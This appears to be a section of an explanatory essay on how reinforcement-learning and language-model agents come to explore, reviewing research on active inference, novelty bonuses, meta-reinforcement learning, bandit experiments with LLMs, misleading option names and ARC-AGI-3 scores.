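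Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on what kind of creature is in the dark room. A creature that had evolved to live in dark rooms would stay, but evolution has given animals models in which they are usually fed, warm and active. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Being fed then has a surprise of 0.1 and being hungry has a surprise of 2.3. After a day in the dark, the animal is hungry and has to go out and eat to lower its surprise.

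This explains why a hungry animal leaves, but it does so by giving expectations the role that goals play in other theories. It doesn't yet explain why a well-fed animal would look around. For that, Friston and others who work on active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action, use a quantity called expected free energy. The agent picks the plan π for which this is lowest:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

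Here o is a future observation, s is the hidden state of the world, and E is an average over what might happen. P(o) is the probability the agent gives to o in the future it prefers. Q represents the agent's beliefs, and KL measures how far the observation would shift them. The first term is therefore low for plans that lead to preferred observations. The second term subtracts the information the agent expects to gain, which is what the knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter maximises.

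Suppose a well-fed animal in a burrow doesn't know whether there is food to the left or to the right, and thinks each equally likely. If it looks out, it will find out which. It gives a preferred probability of 0.4 to darkness and 0.3 to each of the two views outside:

| | First term | Information gained | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | −ln 0.4 = 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Look out | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.51 |

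The animal looks out, although it prefers the dark. Once it knows where the food is, a second look would give no information and score 1.20, so it stays in.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, question where the information term comes from. Supporters often present expected free energy as what you get when you apply free energy to the future. The three argue that the natural way to do that gives a different formula:

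F(π) = E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P(o, s)]

Written in the same way, expected free energy is

G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s)]

F uses the agent's beliefs after the observation, while G uses its beliefs before it. They differ by exactly the expected information gain, so G is F with a bonus for information. By F alone, staying in the burrow scores 0.92 and looking out scores 1.20, so the animal stays in the burrow because the lower score is better. Millidge and his co-authors conclude that exploration doesn't follow from minimising free energy, and that F discourages it. They propose another formula that does contain an information term, based on the gap between the future the agent predicts and the one it wants.

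If minimising surprise doesn't produce the information term in active inference, that term has much the same status as the novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. It may be sensible to include, but in that case a theorist has added it.

### Valuing novelty or behaving as trained

An agent trained on a novelty reward may have come to value novelty, or it may only have learned habits that led it to new places during training. The experiments give some evidence about which of these happened.

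During training, these agents follow novelty quite closely. In one experiment with random network distillation, Burda and colleagues gave the agent no reward for points. The agent explored up to 21 rooms and picked up keys and other objects, but its score later fell because it had no incentive to repeat those actions once they had become routine. Agents that were also rewarded for points often collected all the points they could reliably get and then started taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach.

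But in these cases the training code keeps recalculating the bonus and adjusting the policy to match. The prediction network, which is separate from the policy, holds the record of what is familiar. When developers freeze the policy and remove that network, the agent loses its main way of telling an old room from a new one.

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Mario with curiosity as its only reward, then ran it on other levels without further training. It covered an average distance of 711 on the first level, 319 on the third and 32 on the second. The third level has different structures and enemies but is set in daylight like the first, while the second is dark. The second level offered plenty of novelty, so the agent's failure there suggests that it had learned responses to particular kinds of picture rather than to value novelty. This isn't conclusive, because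 an agent could value novelty and still be unable to make out what was on a dark screen.

More training on curiosity raised the agent's distance on the second level to 466, but cut it on the third from 319 to 98. On the third level, the agent had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass, and everything before the obstacle was familiar. With almost no intrinsic reward, its policy gradually deteriorated and it lost skills it already had. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, although a bored person usually looks for something else to do.

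In Go-Explore, a procedure in the training code searches for new situations, and the final policy then learns from the best recorded runs. That policy can beat the human record without any motive to explore, because the exploration ends before its training begins.

New scenery in Mario is almost always to the right, so an agent that values novelty will behave the same way as one that has a habit of running right. A better test would use a level where everything new is to the left. Only the agent that values novelty would go left there, provided that it could remember where it had been.

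Dubey and Griffiths ran a comparable test on people. They argue that human curiosity serves future reward, and that it should be strongest where more knowledge would most improve a person's later responses. They let 298 people reveal the answer to any of 40 trivia questions after a ten-second wait, then gave them a paid quiz on ten of the questions. Some people knew that the quiz would draw questions at random, and the theory predicts they would mostly reveal the answers they were least sure of. Others knew that it would favour questions they already felt confident about, which should shift their curiosity towards questions of middling confidence. The results fitted these predictions, so people's curiosity seems to respond at least partly to what they will need to know.

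None of the game experiments shows that sort of adjustment in a frozen agent trained only on a novelty reward. To adjust, the agent would need a task that makes some knowledge more useful than the rest. Some agents have learned to explore from a task reward alone. This lack of evidence also matters to anyone who wants to make curiosity an AI's main goal, because rewarding novelty in training might produce only habits that fail in unfamiliar places.

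## Agents that learned to explore from task reward alone

Designers can also train an agent to explore without adding a reward for novelty. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on many related tasks, with several attempts at each, so that it learns how to learn a new one. If information from early attempts raises its reward on later ones, training should make the agent more likely to explore.

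The simplest task of this kind is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among levers whose average payoffs the agent can learn only by pulling them. Suppose lever A always pays 0.5, while lever B has a 40% chance of paying 1 every time and a 60% chance of never paying. An agent with one pull should choose A, because B is worth only 0.4 on average. With two pulls, the agent gets 1.0 if it pulls A twice, but an average of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 if it tries B first and then pulls whichever lever is better. Rewarding the agent for its total payout therefore favours trying B first, even though it gets no separate reward for information.

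Trying B first has no advantage if someone replaces both levers with a new pair after the first pull, or if the agent forgets B's reward. In either case, trying B and then pulling A gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, less than the 1.0 from pulling A twice. Pulling A is also better if training counts only the reward from the first pull, because A gives 0.5 and B gives 0.4.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that an agent trained only on task reward will explore if the task recurs, the agent remembers earlier attempts, and training credits actions for later rewards. They tested this by removing each condition in turn.

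### The experiment

The bandit had three levers, each with its own fixed chance of giving a reward. After every episode, a new bandit replaced the old one with probability 1/n, so each bandit lasted n episodes on average. The second task was Frozen Lake, a small grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Each grid also lasted n episodes on average. Reaching the goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t, so a five-step route gave 0.2 and a ten-step route gave 0.1.

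The agent was a small version of the language model Llama 3.2. It is a transformer, a type of network that takes in a limited stretch of its history at once. The agent could use the last X tokens (words or parts of words) of a record of actions, observations and rewards. Rentschler and Roberts trained it to estimate the reward that would follow each possible action, and it took the action with the highest estimate. In the main version, each later episode counted 90% as much as the one before.

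They put the scores on a scale where random play gets 0 and an agent that already knows the best choice gets 1:

| Condition varied | Setting | Bandit | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episodes per task (n) | 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| | 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| | 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Tokens of memory (X) | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
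| | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| | 32 | −0.052 | not given |

At n = 30, the agent beat Thompson sampling, which scored 0.614 in the same bandits. Thompson sampling acts on hypotheses drawn at random from its current beliefs. It is designed for the long run, so a method trained on tasks of this length can do better.

The grid agent needed more memory than the bandit agent because grid episodes are longer and fill the window sooner. But the bandit agent did at least as well with 256 tokens of memory as with 1,024.

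Removing credit for later episodes lowered the score in the grid from 0.670 to 0.408 but hardly changed it in the bandit. The bandit result was less expected because, judging by the example of levers A and B, an agent without that credit should have no reason to try anything that looks worse now.

### Exploring without planning to learn

Rentschler and Roberts explain the bandit result by what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network trained to predict the next reward would normally learn each lever's average payoff. But suppose its estimate for a little-tested lever varies between 0.2 and 0.8 with incidental details of the history, while its estimate for a well-tested lever stays near 0.5. An agent that always pulls the lever with the highest estimate will then sometimes pull the little-tested one. As evidence builds up, the estimates vary less and the agent's choices become more consistent.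 The agent behaves much as if it were drawing hypotheses at random, even though it gives no weight to what it might learn.

As evidence, the researchers ran the agent many times on the same bandit, starting each run with a different history of random play. The agent's early choices differed between runs, and its later ones became more alike. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory to establish the mechanism. They suggest that the mechanism works less well in the grid because a network has more trouble representing the range of possible rewards many steps ahead.

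Some of the switching also has a simpler explanation. If the levers' chances of paying out are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an untried lever has a one-half chance of paying on average, while a lever that failed on its only pull has a one-third chance. An agent that maximizes only its next reward will therefore switch to an untried lever after a failure. It will stop exploring too soon if the first lever pays, but it will still collect some information.

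An earlier experiment makes the comparison with Thompson sampling more plausible. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to name the best action in a task from a record of someone else's attempts at it. The training code supplied the correct answer each time. If the record made lever A 60% likely to be the best and lever B 40% likely, the ideal prediction assigned them those probabilities. The trained model then picked its own actions at random using the probabilities it predicted, as Thompson sampling does. It explored new bandits about as well as algorithms designed for the purpose, and Lee and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

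An agent can even explore with no reward at all. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had a single distant goal and no bonus for novelty. Its neural network represented each place as a list of numbers, and the agent headed for places whose lists resembled the goal's, which at first meant nearly everywhere. When the agent went somewhere and the goal wasn't there, training made that place's list less like the goal's, so the agent went elsewhere next time. Once it found the goal, training made the lists for places along the successful route more like the goal's. The same thing happened in a simple version that used a table instead of a neural network. Similarly, someone looking for lost keys checks one likely place after another because she wants the keys, and learns where they aren't as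 a by-product.

### How much of the exploration was the agent's own

Rentschler and Roberts's results are weaker evidence for information-seeking than they first appear, partly because the study measured exploration mainly by reward. When n was 1, every episode used a new bandit, so nothing the agent learned could help it later. The agent scored 0.043, while Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.066. We can't tell from these scores whether the agent had stopped exploring or was still exploring without benefit. The same problem applies to the agent with 32 tokens of memory, which might have tried every lever and forgotten the results.

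Rentschler and Roberts also counted which squares the agent visited in one grid over ten trials. It spent 85% of its time on the starting square and the one below it in the first three episodes, and 73% from the eighth episode on. If it had explored first and settled down later, its visits would have been more widely spread at the start. They were not, although Rentschler and Roberts describe the early visits as wide-ranging. The agent was learning, since its time in holes fell from about 9% to almost nothing and it began to reach the goal. They also report that some runs wasted a lot of time walking into walls, and that others found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring.

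The designers also did the exploring during training. They collected all the training data using random actions, so the network received examples of the reward from every lever, including those it would not have chosen itself. Each test also began with a history of random play. When some of that play was on the same bandit or grid, it gave the agent information that the agent had not chosen to gather. Even play on a different one supplied the variety that pseudo-Thompson sampling needs. A network that always chooses the action with the highest estimate makes the same choice given the same history, so differences between runs had to come from outside the network.

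*RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) describes a similar agent that the same two researchers had trained on Frozen Lake a few months earlier. That agent performed poorly when it chose all its own actions, so they began each test with 20 episodes that gradually replaced random moves with the agent's choices. The later agent didn't need this warm-up, but its base model, training data and reward were all different, and nobody has shown which change made the difference.

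A sharper test would add a fourth lever that never gives a reward but lights up the best of the other three when pulled. Thompson sampling would never pull this lever, because it is not the best one under any hypothesis. An agent that predicts only its next reward wouldn't pull it either. An agent that had learned the value of information would pull it first, if the bandit was going to last a few more episodes.

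*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring exploration itself in language models. The researchers gave a model three attempts at each task and rewarded only the number of successes. They trained it on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, then tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. After failing a maze once, the trained model reached 4.69 new squares on its second attempt, compared with 1.64 for the original model and 4.11 for a model trained on single attempts. So most of the gain in exploration did not depend on rewarding several attempts together.

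The models differed much more in how well they used what they had found. On the third attempt at Mastermind, the model trained across attempts succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on single attempts. Lin and colleagues kept the earlier attempts in the model's context window and did not change its weights between attempts.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, found signs that their model was giving up early success to do better on later attempts. At Minesweeper, it succeeded on the first attempt 44% of the time, compared with 52% for the best model trained on single attempts. Within three attempts, the figures were 74% and 55%. A weak first attempt alone doesn't prove that the model was exploring, but its attempts were also more varied. The model wrote a reflection after each failure. When it kept only these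 reflections, without the full record of moves, its success rate within three attempts rose to 80.5%, so a good summary can be more useful to a model than a complete transcript.

A comparison of agents' paths also supports the memory condition. *METTA* (2026), which proposes a memory for agents that face the same maze several times, reports that two older designs tended to repeat the same routes from one episode to the next. The agent with the better memory searched more widely at first and then headed more directly for the goal.

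### When exploring has to begin with a loss

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that training on total reward can teach an agent never to explore, even when exploring would clearly increase that reward. The problem arises early in training, before the agent has learned to use what it finds.

Levers A and B show how this happens. Suppose a new agent makes its second pull at random, regardless of what it learned from the first. Trying B first then earns 0.85 on average and pulling A first earns 0.95, so training makes the agent less likely to try B. Once it stops trying B, it gets no practice in acting on what B reveals, so trying B never becomes worthwhile. The agent ends up earning 1.0, when it could have averaged 1.1 by trying B first and using what it learned.

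In one bandit experiment, an agent had 100 pulls to spread across several levers. One lever always paid 0.5. The others paid 0 on average, but some of them paid much more than 0.5. RL², a standard meta-reinforcement learning method, earned an average total of 56.1, and in four of five training runs the agent pulled only the safe lever and got exactly 50. Thompson sampling got 123.3. RL² did well when the safe lever paid 0 instead, so that trying the others no longer meant a loss on average.

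In a more complex test, an agent could see three reward locations in a maze but could not tell which were good. Only the first one it reached in each episode counted. An untested location had a 30% chance of being good and giving +1, and otherwise gave −1. Trying one therefore had an expected reward of −0.4, but an agent that found a good location could return to it in every later episode. Agents trained with the RL² or VariBAD methods learned to spin on the spot and scored 0. A third method, HyperX, adds a reward for novelty that fades out during training, and its agents averaged only 0.07.

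Norman and Clune avoid the problem by training two policies, as follows:

1. The exploring policy plays an episode without regard to its own score.
2. The exploiting policy receives the record of that episode and tries to score as highly as it can.
3. Training reinforces the exploring policy's actions if the exploiting policy then beats its earlier scores.
4. After training, a search finds how many episodes to spend exploring before switching to the exploiting policy.

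This method scored 127.7 in the bandit and 0.47 in the maze, where perfect play would score at most 0.64. All the reward still comes from the task, but the designers assigned exploration to a separate policy. The exploring policy gains from visiting a new place only when the visit helps the other policy.

The failure that Norman and Clune describe could not have happened in the same way to Rentschler and Roberts's agent. Its training data came from random play, so it couldn't deprive itself of data about a lever by refusing to pull it. The training method also estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will choose well afterwards, so the agent's current poor choices count less against exploration.

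A simpler remedy is to stop counting rewards from the early attempts. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a version by Stadie and colleagues in which only the last episode counts. With levers A and B, an agent that makes its second pull at random then gets 0.45 on that pull, whichever lever it tried first. Exploring no longer lowers its reward, and raises it once the agent learns to use the result. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) offers the same option for training language models to search for information.

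Ignoring early losses is dangerous if the losses are real. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef trying a new recipe in someone's home. Because its exploring policy isn't trained to avoid negative rewards, penalising the robot for a dangerous mistake would have little effect. They suggest adding a separate penalty for unsafe actions to that policy's training.

### Scoring the best of several tries

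Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, change how training scores the agent instead. Their objective, ReMax, imagines that the agent makes M tries at a choice and counts only the best result:

ReMax score = average over possible payoffs of [the best payoff among M tries]

In their example, one of two levers pays 1 and the other pays 0, and the agent is 75% sure that the first lever pays 1. With a single try, it should always pull the first lever, for an average of 0.75. With more tries, only the best result counts, so pulling the same lever again can't help, and the agent does better if it sometimes pulls the other one. If it has two tries and chooses independently on each, the best policy is to pull the first lever 75% of the time, for an average best result of 0.81. With three tries, the best policy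 is to pull it about 63% of the time.

ReMax explores more when there is more to gain. Suppose one lever always pays 2, and another has a 10% chance of being a lever that pays 10 and a 90% chance of being one that pays nothing. The second lever pays only 1 on average, but with two tries ReMax pulls it about 31% of the time. If it instead had a 50% chance of paying 2, its average would still be 1, but ReMax would never pull it because it could not beat the first lever. A common alternative, which rewards the agent for being unpredictable, would pull both versions equally often.

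The tries are imaginary, and the agent does not learn the result of one before making the next. In the two-lever example, an agent that planned its tries together would pull each lever once and always get 1. Under ReMax, the agent makes every try with the same probabilities, so it sometimes pulls the same lever again.

In *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits*, Tong, Komiyama and colleagues (2026) studied this method's regret over a long series of real pulls. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best lever. For payoffs that follow a bell curve, they proved that the average regret per pull shrinks towards zero with any fixed number of tries, provided it is two or more. With exactly two tries, and levers that all have different averages, the total regret grows as slowly in the long run as that of any consistently good method. But if early bad luck makes the best lever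 look very poor, ReMax may take a long time to return to it.

These proofs apply to an agent that keeps explicit beliefs about each lever and updates them correctly. For video games, Nishimori and colleagues replaced these beliefs with a network's changing estimates of each action's value. Their method beat a standard algorithm on a set of four simplified Atari games, even when that algorithm had a bonus for unpredictability or novelty. In Craftax, a larger open-ended game, it reached 11.87% of the maximum reward, compared with 9.31% for the standard algorithm without a bonus and up to 11.85% with a bonus for unpredictability.

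Some of this improvement may have little to do with seeking information. Even when the payoffs are fixed and known, ReMax weakens the push towards the better action as the agent becomes more likely to choose it. If the agent gets two tries and already picks the better action 90% of the time, the push is a fifth as strong as in ordinary training. The agent therefore stays unpredictable for longer. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they observed in the games looked more like random variation than a directed search.

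### Why a fleet of copies may not need curiosity

The agents in all these experiments have to find things out for themselves, but the writer Gwern Branwen argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that many AI systems won't have to. Curiosity, like any learned habit of exploring, is useful only when an agent encounters surprises it can learn from, has a memory, and has enough time to use what it finds. Plants are never curious, and the young are more curious than the old, who have less time left to use what they discover.

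Tasks also have to differ. If the same lever were the best in every bandit, training would store that fact in the network's weights, and the agent would have nothing left to find out. This is why Rentschler and Roberts used bandits that stayed the same for a while and then changed.

Branwen compares a kitten with a robot cat. The kitten has to learn to pounce by playing, because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A manufacturer can copy a trained network into every new robot cat, which then needs only seconds or minutes to adjust to small differences in its body. Developers can also pool the robots' experience and add simulated practice and recordings of people doing foolish things. With so much data, even occasional random actions may provide enough exploration.

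A fleet of robots could explore even if none of them were curious. In the room whose door locks behind whoever goes through, a lone agent that saw a 40% chance that the far side was good would stay put. But a fleet of 1,000 robots could give one of them a fixed belief that the far side was good. That robot would go through to collect the reward, and if it could radio back what it found, the other 999 would know whether to follow. Branwen describes such robots as closed-minded fanatics, each committed to one model of the world until it succeeds or is destroyed.

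Pooling works best for facts that many copies need, such as how to open a common type of door. It helps less with facts specific to one situation. Even with data from a million conversations with other users, a language model would still have to open a particular nurse's spreadsheet, or ask her, to learn that it has two tabs.

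## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly types a command or uses a tool, reads the result and picks its next action. When it starts work in an unfamiliar folder, website or simulated house, it has to act to find out what is there. How readily it does so depends partly on what its developers rewarded in training.

### What each stage of training rewards

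The first stage of training scores the model on how well it predicts the next word in text that people selected, so the model can't improve its score by gathering information. It can still learn how people gather information, because the training text includes detective stories, lab reports and forum threads where programmers tell each other to check the log file first. A model that predicts such text well can also produce it.

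Developers then usually train the model on examples of instructions and good replies. The model is still learning to predict text, but the text now shows the behaviour they want. It learns to do what the assistant in the examples does, whether that is opening a file before editing it or going straight to an answer.

Reinforcement learning on tasks comes last. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method in which the model attempts the same task several times and the training code compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose an agent has to find a mug in a simulated kitchen, and two of its eight attempts succeed. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25, with each success 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below it. Training therefore strengthens the actions in a successful attempt three times as much as it weakens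 those in a failed one.

This method gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If one attempt succeeded because the agent searched the cupboards, and another because it guessed the right cupboard, training reinforces the search and the guess equally. If mugs in the training kitchens are nearly always on the counter, an agent does best by going straight to the counter. Each attempt is also independent, whereas Rentschler and Roberts's agents had repeated episodes on one task, which made exploration worthwhile.

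None of these stages directly rewards the model for finding things out. Prediction can teach it to imitate people who investigate, and task training can reinforce investigation when it leads to success.

### A hundred steps without a task

Ye and colleagues measured how well agents explore by placing them in three text-only simulated worlds. ALFWorld is a set of household rooms, ScienceWorld is a house and yard with laboratory equipment, and TextCraft is a crafting game with hidden recipes. Each agent could take up to 100 steps and was given no task.

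The researchers took a list of discoverable facts from each simulator's internal records. The facts covered places, objects and things the agent could do, such as opening a particular drawer. An agent's coverage is the share of these facts that it discovered. Afterwards, the agent wrote a summary of what it had learned, and a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks in the same world with that summary in its prompt. The last column of this table gives the resulting change in Qwen3-4B's success rate, in percentage points:

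| Explorer | Average coverage | Effect on later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Task training made both Qwen models explore less. In ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 63 of its 100 steps before task training and only 7 after. Stopping early doesn't fully explain the decline, because in ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B took more steps after task training (36 instead of 19) and still discovered slightly less.

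The summaries from weak explorers hurt more than they helped. A vague or incomplete account of a kitchen takes up space in the prompt and can send the next agent to the wrong place. Good's theorem, that free information never lowers the expected result, assumes that the agent responds to information correctly, which a small language model often doesn't do.

Ye and colleagues then trained agents to explore, using coverage as the reward. In their main version, each training batch contained five task attempts for every exploration attempt. In one bedroom they describe, an agent trained this way discovered 87% of the listed facts in 49 steps. It learned that it could carry only one thing at a time by picking up a book and then trying to take a laptop as well. The agent trained only on tasks stopped exploring the same bedroom at the first step, with a coverage of zero, and wrote in its summary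 that it needed to explore the environment to learn more.

Exploration training also improved performance on tasks. These are the success rates for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the three worlds:

| Training | Starts the task at once | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and exploration, 5 to 1 | 77.2% | 79.5% |

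Rewarding the model only for coverage doubled its success at tasks it had not trained on. Adding some exploration to task training raised success by 3.3 points even when the agent had no separate time to explore, and exploring first added another 2.3. In ALFWorld, a model trained on ten exploration attempts for every task attempt succeeded at only 61% of tasks when it started them without exploring first, compared with 90.5% for a model trained at a five-to-one ratio.

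This experiment is better evidence of the agents' ability to explore than of their motive for exploring, because the researchers told them to explore. The prompt called each one a "curious agent" whose goal was to fully understand the environment. An agent that did well may have been good at following that instruction, and one that stopped immediately may have learned from training on tasks to stop once no task remained.

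The agents' behaviour on ordinary tasks, where nobody told them to explore, is better evidence of motive. Ye and colleagues found that, in failed attempts, the agent trained only on tasks repeated an earlier action 63.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for the agent trained on both tasks and exploration. Information-seeking actions made up 1.0% of the first agent's actions and 7.5% of the second's. In one failed attempt, an agent that had explored badly found the mug it was supposed to cool, then issued the same cooling command five times in a row while standing too far from the fridge. Exploration training therefore seems to have left a modest habit of checking that carries over to other tasks.

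Coverage avoids one weakness of the novelty rewards in the game experiments. A television full of static would earn an agent nothing after the first look, because the list of facts is fixed in advance. A simulator can supply that list because it holds a complete record of its own contents, but a company's file system or the open web has no such inventory of what is worth knowing. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that real environments are often too large to explore before starting work, so an agent would need to decide what to look into during the task.

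### Giving up on the best lever

Bandit problems make it easier to see how an agent balances gathering information against collecting reward. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandits with five levers. Before each pull, the model received a summary of how often it had pulled each lever and the lever's average reward, so it didn't need to remember past results. Training runs lasted 50 pulls and test runs lasted 300.

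They compared it with standard methods, including the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB). UCB adds a bonus to each lever's average payoff and pulls the lever with the highest total. In this study, the bonus was 0.5 × √(ln t / n), where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that lever. A lever's bonus shrinks when the algorithm pulls it and slowly grows while the algorithm pulls others, so the algorithm never stops trying any lever for good.

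The researchers trained some models on the payoffs themselves. They rewarded others for choosing the same lever as UCB, and had others imitate worked examples of the UCB calculation. The table gives results for the larger model, which has seven billion weights. The last column counts the runs, out of 64, in which the agent never pulled the best lever from pull 150 onwards:

| Method | Average payoff per pull | Runs that abandoned the best lever |
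|---|---|---|
| Always pull the highest average | 1.01 | 16 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 0 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 3 |
| Qwen before bandit training | 0.79 | 0 |
| Qwen trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 3 |
| Qwen trained on examples of UCB | 1.05 | 4 |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 6 |

Training clearly helped on average. The trained models did about as well as the standard algorithms, and the ones that learned from UCB slightly outperformed UCB itself. But every trained model sometimes abandoned the best lever. The original model never did, because it spread its pulls widely, but this lost it considerable reward, so its record isn't a sign of skilful exploration. The counts are small, and UCB and the model rewarded for matching it differ by only three runs.

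The model rewarded for matching UCB wrote out its reasoning, which included a changed version of the UCB formula in 98% of cases. The bonus had become 0.5 × √(ln(n + 1) / n), where n counts only the pulls of that lever, so it no longer grows while the agent ignores the lever. Suppose the better of two levers has bad luck and averages 0.3 on its first two pulls, while the other settles at 1.0. UCB's bonus for the unlucky lever grows until the algorithm tries it again soon after the 150th pull. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 and the lever's total at 0.67, so the model never goes back to it.

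Chen and colleagues attribute the change to a shortcut that the reward made easy. Early in a run, UCB often picks a lever to learn about it. Later, when most of the pulls happen, it almost always picks the lever with the highest average. A model that picks that lever can therefore match most of UCB's choices without learning why UCB sometimes picks another.

The first row of the table also shows that average reward only weakly discourages this fault. An agent that always pulled the lever with the highest average payoff so far permanently abandoned the best lever in a quarter of its runs. Yet its average payoff was only 3% below UCB's, a difference that a developer looking only at the average would hardly notice. The difference was small because many runs went well, and when the agent settled on the wrong lever, that lever was often nearly as good.

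Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency among larger models to settle early in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* For 50 rounds, an agent had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents. One answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the agent did not know which was which. Over 30 runs, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B mostly chose one partner within the first few rounds and stayed with it, quite often the worse one.

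This mistake mattered little, because always choosing the better partner gives 30 correct answers on average and always choosing the worse one gives 25. Fifty rounds is also barely enough to tell the two apart. Still, the agents could not have known in advance that the gap was so small, and if they had followed the evidence too closely in a case where the choice mattered more, they would have settled just as early.

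### How names discourage looking

Programs such as UCB receive only payoffs, but a language model also reads the names of its options. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested how much the names matter. They gave models three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, so an agent could learn every payoff by trying each option once.

In one version, the options were fields to farm. The researchers named them with random strings, with ranks ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest") or with descriptions such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". Sometimes the names fitted the payoffs, and sometimes the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst fields. The scores below measure regret, where 0 means the agent always chose the best field and 1 means it always chose the worst:

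| | Random strings | Accurate ranks | Swapped ranks | Accurate descriptions | Swapped descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random strings, Qwen3 explored about as well as UCB. With accurate ranks, it did better than UCB because it chose the best field on every turn. When the ranks were swapped, it went straight to the worst field and mostly stayed there. OLMo did so even more consistently.

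An agent can be right to rely on names, since names in the real world are usually informative. The repair robot that was already 90% sure where its part was had no reason to run even a quick scan, and a farmer choosing between a grassland and a desert has little reason to plant a trial crop in the desert. But the language-model agents were overconfident, since checking one other field would take a single turn and the information would be useful on every later turn. Their overconfidence resembles the dogmatic beliefs that can trap AIXI, except that these agents could correct theirs at almost no risk.

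The sign of the payoffs also mattered. When the researchers changed the payoffs to −25, −50 and −75, the models explored much more, even though the gaps between the options stayed the same. Austin and colleagues suggest that models pick up an expectation of normal rewards from their training text, so a first result of 75 seems good enough to stay with but −25 leads them to try something else.

Instructions also changed this behaviour. A warning that the names might be misleading increased exploration slightly, and adding "Make sure to explore" increased it a lot. This is consistent with the instruction prompting agents to explore when their training had not. But when Choi and colleagues prompted agents to balance exploration and exploitation in harder group tasks, the agents often did worse than if they had chosen their partners at random.

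The names had little effect on Gemini's performance, except when it had to recommend clothes to customers with particular tastes in a particular climate. On that task, swapped names raised its regret to 0.56. Austin and colleagues suspect that the other tasks were too easy for Gemini, and that it may rely more on its prior beliefs as tasks get harder. They ran each condition only ten times, so the smaller differences may be chance.

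### Games without instructions

Most of the models in these experiments were small or old by the end of 2026. The best evidence about stronger ones comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to press buttons and watch what changes to learn how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs to win compared with people, so pressing buttons at random doesn't help much.

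Early results were poor, with scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

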